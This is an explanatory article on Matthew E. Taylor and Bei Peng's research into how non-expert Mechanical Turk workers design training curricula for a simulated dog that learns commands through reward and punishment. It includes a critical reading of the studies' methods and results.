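# Matthew E. Taylor's studies of how non-experts design curricula for learning agents

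## Why study how non-experts choose an agent's training tasks?

Between 2016 and 2018, Matthew E. Taylor, a computer scientist then at Washington State University, studied how people without expertise in machine learning choose and order practice tasks for a learning program, or agent. He worked with his doctoral student Bei Peng and four colleagues. The agent, a simulated dog in a simulated house, had to learn to carry out written commands such as "move the bag to the yellow room." Paid online workers each put together a series of tasks, called a curriculum, for the dog.

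The work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a popular approach to tasks that require a sequence of decisions and give only limited feedback from the environment. In the standard version, the environment returns a number, called the reward, and the agent adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can over time. If a household robot earned a point only when it got a bag to the yellow room, it could wander for a long time before learning anything.

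A person who watches the robot can shorten the search by rewarding a push toward the right door and punishing a wrong turn. But human feedback is harder to interpret than a number, partly because a lack of feedback also carries information. Taylor gave Fredrickson two examples in *Animal training techniques teach robots new tricks*, an article from the university's news service. A dog trainer may withhold a treat to signal a mistake, while a professor who marks only the wrong answers on a test lets students know that the rest are right.

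Transfer means using what an agent learned in one task, the source task, to help it learn another, the target task. A robot that can already follow "move to the yellow room" has part of what it needs for "move the bag to the yellow room." A curriculum extends this to a series of tasks. The robot might learn to find the yellow room, then to push the bag into a red room, and finally to move the bag to the yellow room. The usual definition, given in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is training on a series of simpler tasks and transferring the knowledge to learn a difficult one faster.

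### From robot soccer to human teachers

Taylor came to the question through transfer learning. In *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007) trained simulated soccer players at Keepaway, a drill in which keepers try to hold on to the ball while takers try to steal it. Four keepers facing three takers needed 30.84 hours of simulated play to learn to hold the ball for an average of 11.5 seconds. Keepers that first practiced three against two for 3,000 rounds needed only 9.12 hours on the larger game, or 18.79 hours including the practice. With 6,000 rounds of practice, the larger game took only slightly less time, 8.56 hours, and the total rose to 30.21 hours. The later dog studies also measured both training on the target task alone and training overall, but they counted rewards and punishments instead of hours.

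The soccer work also included a small curriculum. Players that learned three against two, then four against three, then five against four spent 6.19 hours on the last game, about 27% of the 22.58 hours needed to learn it from scratch. The middle step may not have been worth including, however. Players that went straight from three against two to five against four needed slightly longer on the final game (6.76 hours) but less time overall (8.18 hours, compared with 8.86).

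A poorly chosen practice game could slow learning. Taylor and his coauthors built a variant of Keepaway called Giveaway, which had the same players but reversed the reward, so the keepers did best by losing the ball quickly. After 3,000 rounds of Giveaway, the keepers needed 32.94 hours to learn four-against-three Keepaway, longer than they needed with no practice. In each of these experiments, the researchers picked the practice games themselves and worked out by hand how the players and moves in one game corresponded to those in the next.

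In a short symposium paper, *Assisting Transfer-Enabled Machine Learning Algorithms*, Taylor (2009) observed that nobody had a systematic method for constructing a sequence of training tasks. He proposed that people are well suited to developing curricula, but that it would take significant research to learn what makes a curriculum effective for a machine. Little was also known about the best way for humans to teach agents, according to the abstract (reproduced on Grantome) of a National Science Foundation award that later supported the dog studies.

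Most of the work that followed left non-experts out. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) found that earlier curricula came either from the designers of the learning algorithm, who know the problem well, or from algorithms that pick examples of rising difficulty to match the learner's current ability. Some of these automatic methods created new practice tasks, and others built a sequence from existing ones. But Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, whose 2009 paper on curriculum learning is a standard reference, had pointed out that people often rely on intuition to tell simple tasks from complex ones, and that it would be worth finding out how they do it.

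### Teaching one concept and teaching several

In the closest earlier experiment, reported in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people on a university campus to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first laid out photographs of common objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. The participant then held up cards one at a time and told the robot the label, using as few cards as seemed necessary. The researchers did not tell participants that the robot was not learning and was programmed only to follow movement with its gaze.

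The setup let them compare two conflicting theories of teaching. The robot only has to learn a single threshold on a line, and in theory two cards are enough to teach it: the least graspable object that still counts as graspable, and the most graspable one that does not. These cards are also the easiest to confuse. The curriculum principle instead recommends starting with the clearest cases and working toward the threshold.

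Nobody started near the boundary. Twenty participants began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. The researchers sorted the full sequences, which averaged about eight cards, into three strategies. Fourteen people showed cards from both extremes and moved toward the boundary, as the curriculum principle predicts. Another fourteen worked along the line from one end, and three showed only graspable objects. Asked why they had avoided the boundary, most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

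Khan and colleagues also offered a reason why starting at the extremes could be sensible. Suppose that the learner does not know that graspability is the feature that matters. It attends to one feature at a time and picks at random among the rules that fit the cards so far. Let *a* be the graspability of the positive card and *b* that of the negative card, on a scale from 0 to 1 with the true threshold at ½, and let *c* be the total difference between the two cards on irrelevant features such as color. The learner's expected error after two cards is then

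[(½ − *b*)² + (*a* − ½)² + *c*] / [2(*a* − *b* + *c*)].

With no irrelevant features, *c* is zero, and two cards on either side of the threshold bring the error close to zero. Once *c* is above zero, the same two cards leave the error near 50%, which is chance, because they differ in almost everything except graspability. Cards from the two extremes do better, with an error of 37.5% if *c* is 1. This is a rationalization after the fact. The researchers supposed that their participants assumed, perhaps unconsciously, that the robot noticed many features, but the experiment did not test that.

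Choosing tasks for the dog is a different problem from teaching the robot about graspability. Graspability is one concept, so the teacher only decides where on the line to begin and which way to move. The command "move the bag to the yellow room" depends on at least two concepts, the bag and the yellow room, so there is no single line from easy to hard. The teacher has to decide whether to introduce the concepts separately or together, and among how many other rooms and objects. The dog must also take many steps to complete a task, while the robot only had to hear a label. The robot in the 2011 study never learned, so the experiment could show how people teach but not how well their teaching works. A simulated dog that does learn lets researchers measure that. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) had asked much the same question about machine learners in general: how well do people teach when nobody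 instructs them, and can researchers influence them to teach better?

### A dog that slows down when it is unsure

Before the team let non-experts choose the training tasks, it studied people who gave only reward and punishment. Human trainers tire and give less feedback over time. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) tried to get the remaining feedback where the virtual dog most needed it by changing how fast the dog moved.

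The team measured the dog's uncertainty at each step as the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the dog assigned to each action being the right one. Entropy is zero when the dog is certain and rises as the probabilities even out. An S-shaped function converted *H* into a pause between steps, which lasted about half a second at zero entropy, 1.25 seconds at an entropy of 0.5, and almost two seconds at an entropy of 1. The team chose these limits after a pilot study in which slower dogs took more time to train but received more feedback and needed fewer actions.

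In the main experiment, 60 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each trained two dogs on the same three commands. One dog moved at a constant speed, fast or slow, and the other varied its speed. The variable-speed dog took fewer actions to learn than the fast dog and less time than the slow one. How often training succeeded did not differ significantly. People responded to a larger share of the variable-speed dog's actions when it moved slowly.

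The reason they did so is less certain. Fredrickson describes the slow movement as a signal to the user that the dog is unsure, but Peng and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence for or against people reading it that way. A slower dog also leaves more time to press a button, and one participant reported feeling less stress when it slowed down. Telling people in advance what the speed meant led them to give more feedback, but the dog's accuracy, training time and number of actions stayed about the same.

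Of the 86.7% of workers who had a preference, 73% favored the constant-speed dog even though it was less efficient, mostly because they found it easier to predict or control. The team asked when, if ever, an agent should behave in the way that performs best if its users would prefer something else.

Taylor told Fredrickson that he would have liked everyone to be able to program but thought that unlikely, so the team needed "a way for everyone to train robots – without programming." The speed study gave people a rather narrow role by that standard, because the researchers had fixed the commands, the rooms and the set of tasks, and participants could only reward, punish or do nothing. Peng and colleagues listed letting users specify the sequence of tasks themselves as one of the next steps. In the curriculum studies, people chose the tasks and a program gave the rewards and punishments.

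### The papers and the reasons behind them

All six researchers wrote *An Empirical Study of Non-Expert Curriculum Design for Machine Learners*, a 2016 workshop paper. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues followed it with a longer workshop paper (2017), *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, which reported that non-experts could design useful curricula but left changes to the learning algorithm for later. The group presented an extended abstract under the same title at that year's main conference on autonomous agents, in São Paulo. Peng (2017) was the sole author of a two-page abstract at the same conference, which shares its main title, *How Do Humans Teach*, with the 2011 graspability study. The 2018 journal article, also titled *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, added a modified algorithm that exploits the habits the team had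 observed. The research also forms the last part of Peng's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Human Teachers* (2018), which Taylor supervised. The earlier parts cover the variable-speed dog and how to interpret human feedback.

The journal article does not state who did which part of the work. Peng is the first author of every paper in the series, including this one. Two of the dog's components came from earlier papers by the same group. James MacGlashan, who had been a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University, led the 2014 paper on teaching an agent commands through reward and punishment. Robert Loftin, a doctoral student at North Carolina State University, led the paper on the algorithm that interprets a trainer's feedback. The article's remaining authors were professors Michael Littman at Brown and David Roberts at North Carolina State.

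In the 2018 article, Peng and colleagues say they wanted to find general principles that make some ways of designing a curriculum better than others, and hoped to build learning algorithms and interfaces that suit the way people already tend to teach. They had both aims because they expected that as robots and virtual agents spread, more users would be non-experts who need to teach them new skills without writing code. In the extended abstract, they add that research on human education has stressed the curriculum for decades, while research on how people teach agents had concentrated on feedback. They suspected that ordinary people might design good curricula for agents, since a teacher who can tell what is too easy or too hard for a student may be able to do the same for a machine.

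That suspicion matters more for the aim of finding principles of good design, because non-experts' curricula can reveal such principles only if at least some of those curricula are good. An algorithm that fits people's habits could be useful even if those habits are poor, because users will follow them anyway.

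## How does the simulated dog learn, and how much does a curriculum help it?

The team needed to measure the simulated dog's progress to tell good curricula from poor ones. The dog's house works much like the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a floor plan. The dog moves one square at a time in four directions and pushes an object by walking into it. The objects are chairs, bags, backpacks and baskets. Objects and rooms come in five colors, and doors connect the rooms. A command tells the dog either to go to a room or to take an object to one.

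Peng and colleagues offered curriculum designers 16 room layouts in a four-by-four grid, with more rooms toward the right and more objects toward the bottom. Layout 1, at the top left, has no objects and allows only one task. Layout 16, at the bottom right, has five rooms and three objects. Each source task pairs a layout with one of the commands listed for it, for a total of 94 source tasks. These include tasks that can teach "bag" and "yellow room," but not the target command, "move the bag to the yellow room."

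The team tested the dog on that command in two further layouts, each with five rooms, a chair, a bag and a backpack. Both layouts allow the same number of tasks, but Peng and colleagues consider the second harder because more of the possible goals remain plausible while the dog is on its way to the right one. The way the dog learns explains why this should require more feedback.

### From a command to a goal

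The dog starts with a map of the house and a planning program that finds the best route to any goal. It doesn't know what the words in a command mean, so learning a task means working out which goal the command refers to. The soccer players in Taylor's earlier work, by contrast, had to learn the skill itself.

The command-learning system comes from *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, by MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues. Its designer supplies two task templates, "the dog is in a room" and "an object is in a room." For each house, the program lists every way to fill in the templates and writes each task as a string of code words. For example, taking a yellow object to a red room becomes "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room."

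IBM Model 2, a statistical model built in the early 1990s to translate between human languages, connects these strings to English. It stores the probability that a word in one language produces a given word in the other, and the probability that a position in one sentence corresponds to a position in the other. The dog starts with arbitrary values for both.

When a command arrives, the program computes a prior, meaning the probability of each task before the dog has received any feedback on it. Let *e* be the English command, *s* the starting state of the house, *t* a task, *l* a template and *c* a set of constraints such as "the room is red." Then

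Pr(*t* | *e*, *s*) ∝ Σ*ₗ* Pr(*l* | *s*) Pr(*t* | *s*, *l*) Σ*꜀* Pr(*c* | *s*, *l*, *t*) Pr(*e* | *l*, *c*).

A task scores well if it is possible in the house and if some description of it would be likely to produce the command. In a simple house, the first condition rules out many tasks. If the house contains only one object, the dog can follow "take the purple bag to the blue room" without knowing "purple" or "bag," as long as it recognizes that the task is to move something and knows "blue."

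The dog plans a route for every possible task and starts on the route for the most likely task. After each step the trainer rewards it, punishes it or does nothing, and the program revises the probability of each task. If another task becomes the most likely, the dog switches to that task's route. Training on the task ends the first time the dog stops at the correct goal.

The program then pairs the English command with every possible code string, weights each pair by the string's current probability, and retrains the translation model on all the pairs collected so far. The dog carries only the retrained model into its next task, so a curriculum can help only by improving the dog's guesses about what words mean.

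MacGlashan and colleagues tried the system with one trainer, one of the authors, who used a curriculum of seven commands: four about going to rooms in houses without objects, then three about moving the only object in the house. The dog interpreted the last three correctly without needing feedback. It then carried out all five test commands in a new house with a purple chair and a blue bag, two combinations it had not seen before. The trial did not compare this curriculum with a different order or with no practice, so it showed that the dog could learn but not that the sequence helped.

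In the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues make an early argument for a curriculum. Planning for every possible task becomes impractical as houses get bigger, so they suggested starting the dog in simple houses, where it could easily learn words. In a complex house, it would then need to consider only the most likely goals.

### Learning from reward and punishment

The program interprets feedback using Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL). In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) treat a reward as evidence of what the trainer wants, not as a quantity to maximize. In their model, the trainer first judges whether the dog's action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was right stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. A trainer who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability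 μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it.

In the house, an action is right if it lies on a best route to the trainer's goal. The chance of a reward is (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) after a right action and ε(1 − μ⁺) after a wrong one. After each piece of feedback, the program multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance of getting that feedback if the goal were the true one, then rescales the results to add up to one.

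Suppose, as an invented example, that only two goals are possible, A and B, and the dog considers them equally likely. The trainer makes mistakes 20% of the time and responds to half of the dog's actions, right or wrong. The dog takes a step that fits only goal A, and the trainer rewards it. The chance of that reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if A is the true goal and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if B is the true goal, so the odds move from even to 4:1 in favor of A. A second reward for such a step moves them to 16:1, a probability of about 94%. A punishment for another such step would then bring them back to 4:1. Silence doesn't change the odds, since this trainer is silent half the time whichever goal is true.

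A reward for a step that fits both goals doesn't help the dog tell them apart either. In their study of the variable-speed dog, Peng and colleagues gave the example of a long hallway. If every plausible goal lies beyond it, the dog can be sure of its next step without knowing where it should end up. The second target layout is probably harder for the same reason. If several goals share much of the dog's route, many of the trainer's rewards do little to show which goal is correct.

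A trainer's silence is informative when it follows one kind of action more often than the other. MacGlashan and colleagues repeated their seven-command trial with a trainer who could only punish, and set the dog's model of the trainer to match. The dog misread only the first and third commands, so it received no reward or punishment on the other five. It still carried out four of the five test commands, and corrected its mistake on the fifth after a single punishment.

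Loftin and colleagues also found evidence from a larger group of people that this reading of feedback works. They asked volunteers to teach a dog to chase off rats that approached from 12 points around a screen. The dog learned every correct response in 53% of the sessions that used SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that converted feedback into numbers. That task didn't involve language or route planning. For the house tasks, Peng, Loftin and colleagues found in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (2015) that 30 online workers taught the dog the right behavior 90% of the time.

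### Two tests and three simulated trainers

A program trained the dog in the curriculum studies, so the researchers could run the same curriculum as often as they liked. They tested whether each curriculum lowered target-task feedback, the number of rewards and punishments the dog needed on the target task, compared with no practice. They also tested whether it lowered total feedback, which includes the feedback given during practice. The second test is harder to pass because the practice has to save more feedback than it uses.

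In both tests, the team estimated the trainer's effort by counting only explicit feedback. This count leaves out the time trainers spent watching the dog without giving feedback and the work of choosing the tasks.

The team wrote three simulated trainers. The correct trainer responds to half of the dog's actions and is always right. The error-prone trainer also responds to half, but 20% of its responses are wrong. The entropy-driven trainer is always right and responds only where the dog is unsure what to do next. It measures that uncertainty with the same entropy formula that set the variable-speed dog's pace, responding to half of the actions when the entropy is above 0.1 and to none when it is lower. In the hallway, where all the goals require the same step, this trainer would not respond, and the dog would lose almost no information.

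The team's papers give different error rates for human trainers, so it is unclear how closely the error-prone trainer resembles a person. In the 2017 workshop paper, Peng and colleagues wrote that earlier work in a similar setting had found a human error rate of roughly 20%. In the 2018 article, the team put the rate below 10% and called 20% a worst case. They cited *Learning Something from Nothing*, in which Loftin, Peng and colleagues estimated error rates of 8.5% among volunteers and 3.4% in a group of online workers.

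The lower figures are better documented, but they come from the rat-chasing task, where a trainer can easily see whether the dog ran to the correct side. Judging whether one step in a five-room house lies on the best route is harder, so people may make more mistakes there. If the measured rates also apply to the house task, a typical person falls between the correct trainer and the error-prone one.

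### What random curricula achieved

Before asking anyone to design a curriculum, the team measured how random curricula affect the dog's learning. A program generated 200 curricula at each length from one task to four, allowing repeats. The team ran each curriculum 20 times with each simulated trainer, for both target layouts, and compared the results with those of a dog that started directly on the target task. There are 94 possible curricula of one task, 8,836 of two and about 78 million of four, so 200 is a very small sample of the four-task curricula.

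Some of the 94 source tasks were more likely than others to appear in these curricula. According to the 2018 article, the program randomly picked one of the 16 layouts and then one of its commands. The only task in layout 1, going to the yellow room, therefore came up about once in 16 draws. This task is also useful, since "yellow room" is half of the target command.

The dog needed less feedback on the target task after random practice than after none. This held at every curriculum length, with every trainer and in both target layouts, and longer curricula reduced the feedback more than shorter ones. Since the dog starts out knowing no words, almost any practice probably teaches it something, even if only that "move to" and "room" go together. A human-designed curriculum that beats no practice may therefore be no better than a random one.

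The reduction in feedback was also larger in the harder layout, and Peng and colleagues conclude from this that curricula help more as the target task becomes more complex. The evidence for that general claim is rather thin. It comes from only two layouts, with the same command and the same numbers of rooms and objects. It also compares absolute reductions, and a task that needs more feedback to begin with has more room for reduction.

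Curricula did much worse on the second test. In the easier layout, random curricula of every length failed to reduce total feedback on average, because the practice took at least as much feedback as it saved. In the harder layout, all four lengths reduced the total, but only under the correct trainer. There, curricula of four tasks needed less total feedback than curricula of three. Under the error-prone and entropy-driven trainers, few curricula lowered the total.

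Peng and colleagues suggest a different reason for each of the two failures. Mistaken feedback makes it harder for the dog to use what it learned in earlier tasks. The entropy-driven trainer gives so little feedback to begin with that practice can't reduce that amount by much.

All of these differences that the team tested between practice and no practice were statistically significant. Even small differences could reach significance here, because each average covers 200 curricula run 20 times each. The team published the feedback counts only as bar charts, so the differences in those counts can only be estimated.

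### Does the trainer change which curricula are best?

One of the main findings of the 2018 article is that the trainer's feedback style does not affect the relative quality of different curricula. If so, a designer could choose the tasks first and the feedback style later. Peng and colleagues similarly conclude that in a harder domain one could pick whichever feedback strategy needs the fewest actions.

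For target-task feedback, the results mostly support them. Longer curricula beat shorter ones under all three trainers. In the 2017 paper, Peng and colleagues also reported a statistically significant interaction between trainer and curriculum length (p < 0.05), which means that how much the extra tasks helped depended on who was training the dog, even though the ranking stayed the same.

The claim is hard to maintain for total feedback. In the harder layout, comparing a random curriculum with no curriculum gave one result under the correct trainer and generally the opposite result under the other two. The team also reports an advantage of four tasks over three only for the correct trainer. Someone who wants to keep total feedback down would need to know what kind of trainer the dog will have before deciding whether to use a curriculum.

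The comparison is also coarser than the claim that the trainer does not change which curricula are best, because it uses averages for groups of 200 curricula of equal length. A more direct test would rank the individual curricula under each trainer and check whether the rankings agree, but neither paper reports one.

### Adding rooms or adding objects

Length is a crude description of a curriculum, so in the 2017 paper the team also sorted the transitions between consecutive tasks into five types. A room transition increases the number of rooms, an object transition increases the number of objects, and a combined transition increases both. A repeat transition gives the dog the same task again. Any other transition, such as going back to a simpler house, counts as "other."

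The researchers chose layouts 1, 3, 9 and 11, which combine fewer or more rooms with fewer or more objects. They ran every possible curriculum of two or three tasks from these layouts, for both target layouts, using only the correct trainer.

Adding rooms generally worked best. Among two-task curricula, room transitions led to the lowest total feedback and the lowest or second-lowest target-task feedback. Combined transitions were the worst for target-task feedback, and object transitions were the worst for total feedback. Among three-task curricula, room transitions again led to the lowest total feedback, while object transitions were the worst for both total and target-task feedback.

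Peng and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that every command names a room but only some name an object, so practice at telling rooms apart is useful more often. Combined transitions did badly, which fits the idea that a learner should meet one new difficulty at a time, but object transitions also did badly even though they add only one new difficulty.

The three-task result is harder to interpret than the two-task one. The four layouts have only two different room counts, so a three-task curriculum can add rooms only once, and its other step must be of a different type. That other step may account for some of the effect the team attributes to adding rooms. The team also did not repeat the analysis with the error-prone or entropy-driven trainer, under which the total training effort for a curriculum had looked so different.

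## What curricula did non-experts design, and how good were they?

The team used the random curricula as a baseline for judging the ones people designed. Peng and colleagues recruited 95 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as they had for the speed study, and asked each to choose practice tasks for the dog. Random practice had made a bigger difference on the harder of the two target layouts, so they used that one, expecting the effects of people's choices to be clearer.

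### How the workers designed their curricula

Each worker first took a color blindness test and answered a survey about their experience training dogs. A tutorial then took them through two examples of the dog learning a command from reward and punishment, and taught them to use the interface. Their instructions were to design a set of assignments "so that the dog can quickly complete the target assignment." Workers earned $0.50 plus a bonus that depended on the quality of their curriculum. They took 22 minutes and 18 seconds on average, so the base pay was about $1.35 an hour.

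Workers could pick any of the 16 layouts and any of the commands listed for it, in any order. A curriculum needed at least one task but had no maximum length, and workers could repeat tasks. The target task stayed visible on the right of the screen. After finishing a design, the worker watched the correct trainer, the program that never makes a mistake, train the dog on it. The worker then had to redesign the curriculum at least once, and could keep redesigning and watching before submitting a final version.

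In their 2020 survey, Narvekar and colleagues, including Peng, wrongly write that a human trainer gave the feedback in this study. In the extended abstract, Peng and colleagues state that participants only designed the curricula. The results therefore measure how well people choose tasks, without the mistakes and fatigue that come with giving feedback.

Peng and colleagues removed 15 of the 95 workers for either finishing in under five minutes or submitting two curricula with only one task each. They reasoned that these workers had misunderstood the job or were rushing to get paid. The time limit is a reasonable way to catch people who rushed. Removing workers for designing short curricula is more questionable, because it changes what the study was meant to measure. It raised the average length of the human curricula, while the random baseline kept all 200 of its one-task curricula. The team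 doesn't report how many workers it removed for each reason.

That left 80 workers. The team analyzed only the first and last design from each, 160 curricula in all. The curricula had 3.4 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0, so some must have had more than four. The team ran each curriculum 20 times, always starting with an untrained dog.

### Results against no practice and random practice

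Compared with no practice, the workers' curricula significantly reduced the number of rewards and punishments given on the target task under all three simulated trainers. Under the correct trainer, they also reduced total feedback, including feedback given during practice. Peng and colleagues give no significance test for this reduction in total feedback, and they report no such reduction under the error-prone and entropy-driven trainers.

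Later summaries tend to drop these details. The abstract of Peng's dissertation, *Learning from Human Teachers*, says that non-experts can design curricula that give better overall performance than learning from scratch. Narvekar and colleagues say that performance improved on both the target task and the whole curriculum, but they don't mention that the second result depended on the trainer. Random curricula had already achieved both results.

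The comparison with random curricula is more informative. The dog needed less feedback on the target task after practicing on the workers' curricula than after practicing on random ones (p < 0.01), and this advantage did not differ significantly between the three trainers. But the dog needed more total feedback with the workers' curricula than with the random ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that non-experts did better than chance at preparing the dog for the target task, but not at reducing the overall effort of teaching it.

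The workers' curricula averaged 3.4 tasks and the random ones 2.5, which could explain part of both differences. Longer random curricula had reduced target-task feedback more, so random curricula averaging 3.4 tasks would probably also have reduced it more than those averaging 2.5. Each extra task also takes some feedback to teach, which can raise the total, though it had not always done so for the random curricula.

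The team could have tested whether people picked better tasks by comparing the workers' curricula of up to four tasks with random ones of the same length, using data it already had. It reported no such comparison in the 2017 workshop paper or the 2018 article, so the result shows only that people's curricula prepared the dog better than the random set did.

The 160 curricula also came from only 80 people, and a person's first and last designs are probably similar, so the sample is effectively smaller than 160. The analysis Peng and colleagues describe doesn't account for this.

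Neither study compared the workers with experts, so there is no way to know how far the newcomers in the dog study fell short of experts, if they did. Narvekar and colleagues discuss earlier work on NERO, a video game in which the player trains a team of simulated robots for combat. Programmers who knew the game designed the curricula in that work, and it was unclear whether a new player could do as well. The dog study's team also didn't look for the best possible curriculum, although running every two-task curriculum 20 times with one trainer would have taken less than twice as many runs as the random baseline.

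### Did the workers get feedback on their designs?

Peng and colleagues stress that people designed useful curricula without feedback on the quality of their work. This is true in that nobody gave them a score or told them how many rewards and punishments the dog had needed. The team listed showing people a score as a next step.

The workers watched the dog train on every task they had chosen and on the target task, so they could see where it went the wrong way and whether it hesitated between goals. They then had to change the curriculum. Someone who saw the dog push a chair toward the yellow room, for example, could have added a task about the bag. But they had no way to judge whether the dog was learning fast or slowly, because they could compare their curriculum only with their own earlier attempts.

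The team pooled the workers' first and last designs when it measured performance, and neither paper reports whether the redesigned curricula were any better. The first designs are a cleaner test of whether the tutorial is enough to teach people to design useful curricula, since the workers made them before seeing the dog train on anything they had chosen. If only the last designs beat random practice, watching the dog was probably important.

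### What the workers chose to teach

The clearest pattern in the workers' curricula was the use of commands that mentioned the target concepts, "bag" and "yellow room." Most commands mentioned at least one of them in 72.5% of the workers' curricula, compared with 55.8% of the random curricula.

Curriculum length also complicates this comparison. A two-task curriculum meets the standard only if both commands include a target concept, while a three-task curriculum can have one command that doesn't. The 55.8% figure implies that roughly 63% of randomly drawn commands included a target concept. At that rate, about 63% of one-task curricula would meet the standard by chance, as would 39% of those with two tasks, 69% with three and 52% with four. An ordinary mix of lengths would still give a rate well below 72.5%, so the workers probably did prefer target concepts.

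It also seems to have helped. The team split the workers' curricula into those that met this standard, about 116 of the 160, and the rest. Under the correct trainer, the dog needed less feedback, both on the target task and in total, with the curricula that concentrated on target concepts (p < 0.01). Length is a less likely explanation here than in the comparison with random curricula, because extra tasks would more often lower target-task feedback but raise total feedback. The benefit also makes sense because practice with "blue room" teaches the dog little about "yellow" or "bag."

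Peng and colleagues say this shows that the strategy led to better curricula. That claim is a little too strong, because the workers chose which concepts to teach. Those who noticed that "bag" mattered may also have picked more suitable layouts. A firmer test would keep a curriculum's layouts and change only its commands. The team also reports this comparison only for the correct trainer.

In the survey, 67.3% of participants reported some experience with training dogs, and Peng and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why participants concentrated on the target concepts. The researchers don't report whether people with that experience designed different or better curricula than people without it. These non-experts may have known nothing about machine learning, but most had already taught an animal with rewards and corrections. The team had drawn the agent as a dog because people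 are familiar with training dogs. The same participants might do less well with a robot arm or a piece of software, where that experience would help less.

### Which layouts they preferred

The team also counted how many workers used each of the 16 layouts at least once. In their first designs, workers who saw the grid in its usual arrangement were most likely to pick layouts 1, 2, 6, 12 and 16, which come from both ends of the range of difficulty. Layouts 1 and 2 are the two simplest that include a yellow room, and layout 6 is one of the two simplest that include an object. Layouts 12 and 16 are among the most similar to the target house.

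To test whether the screen's arrangement caused this, the team showed the grid in two ways, each to 40 workers. The easy-first screen ("gradually complex") kept the usual arrangement, with layout 1 at the top left. The hard-first screen ("gradually simple") had layout 16 at the top left, with fewer objects toward the right and fewer rooms toward the bottom. Workers with the hard-first screen favored layouts 1, 12 and 16 in their first designs. The two groups did not differ statistically significantly on any of the 16 layouts, which Peng and colleagues take to suggest that the arrangement doesn't influence which layouts people prefer.

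With only 40 people in each group, the test could have missed a fairly large effect. If half of one group chose a layout, about three quarters of the other would have had to choose it for the difference to be significant.

The way the team rearranged the grid is a bigger problem. Layouts 1 and 16 traded places, as did layouts 2 and 12, so four of the five favorites on the easy-first screen filled the same four positions on the hard-first screen. A worker who liked to start in one corner and finish in the opposite one would have picked layouts 1 and 16 on either screen. The result fits either a preference for the simplest and most target-like houses or a preference for corners. Placing the layouts at random on the grid would have separated the two explanations.

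### Four principles of curriculum design

From these choices, Peng and colleagues infer four principles that they believe "savvy" participants prefer to follow:

1. Isolate complexity.
2. Use the simplest layouts available, so as to introduce one complexity at a time.
3. Choose the layouts most similar to the target.
4. Add complexity by building on earlier tasks, without going back to introduce a new kind.

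The third principle has the most direct support, since layouts 12 and 16 were popular on both screens. The popularity of layout 1 supports the second principle's preference for simple layouts. But the counts record only whether a worker used a layout, so they can't show whether workers moved from simple houses to complex ones or added one complexity at a time.

In the workshop paper, Peng and colleagues sorted the workers' steps between tasks into the same five types as in their simulations, and found that steps adding both rooms and objects were the rarest on either screen. This fits the idea of isolating complexity, but such a step also meant moving to a new row and a new column of the grid, which people may do less often anyway. Neither paper reports how often workers went back to introduce a new kind of complexity, so the fourth principle is an interpretation.

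The papers also differ in how confidently they present the principles. The workshop paper and the journal article introduce them with "we believe," while the extended abstract lists them as findings. None of the three defines a savvy participant or shows that people who followed the principles designed better curricula. The team linked only one habit to better learning, concentrating on target concepts, and it isn't one of the four principles.

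### Choosing tasks and ordering them

A curriculum consists of a set of tasks and their order, and most of the results so far concern the set. The workshop paper contains the only direct evidence on how the workers ordered their tasks, and the arrangement of the screen did affect this. The most common step was to a house with more rooms for workers who saw the easy-first screen, while for those who saw the hard-first screen it was one in the "other" category, which includes going to a simpler house and giving a different command in the same house. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p well below 0.01).

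This is what one would expect if many workers picked tasks in reading order. Moving along a row adds rooms on the easy-first screen and removes objects on the hard-first screen. Some of what looks like a teaching strategy may therefore come from the interface. The 2018 article reports that the arrangement did not significantly change which layouts people chose, but it omits the analysis showing that the arrangement changed the steps between them.

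The two groups may not be fully comparable. In the workshop paper, Peng and colleagues say they assigned participants to a screen at random, but in the journal article they describe two experiments, the first with the easy-first screen and the second with the hard-first one. If they recruited the groups at different times, the groups may have differed in other ways.

Although the two groups' curricula took different steps, they led to similar results on both target-task and total feedback. Peng and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the grid doesn't affect how well people design curricula. Another possibility is that the order of tasks has little effect on what this dog learns. Each retraining of the translation model covers all the practice so far, so the dog may end up with much the same vocabulary whichever task came first. Order could still affect how much feedback the practice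 itself takes, because a complex house is harder to learn in when the dog knows no words.

The team's simulations give another reason to doubt that moving from easy to hard is always best. In the workshop paper, steps in the "other" category led to better results than steps that added objects or added both rooms and objects. But the categories also contain different layouts, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of task order from the effect of task choice. The simulations included each pair of tasks in both orders, so comparing the two orders would have isolated the effect of order, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

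Neither paper reports shuffling the workers' curricula, which would show whether people's order was better than a random order of the same tasks. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a small language model in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained the model on a fixed collection of text, once in random order and once in each of six orders that ran from easy to hard by a different measure of difficulty. Five of the six sorted versions did better than the shuffled one early in training, but the advantage narrowed later. Sorting by variety of vocabulary raised the model's best score by 1.8%, while sorting by predictability helped at first and then led to a noticeable drop.

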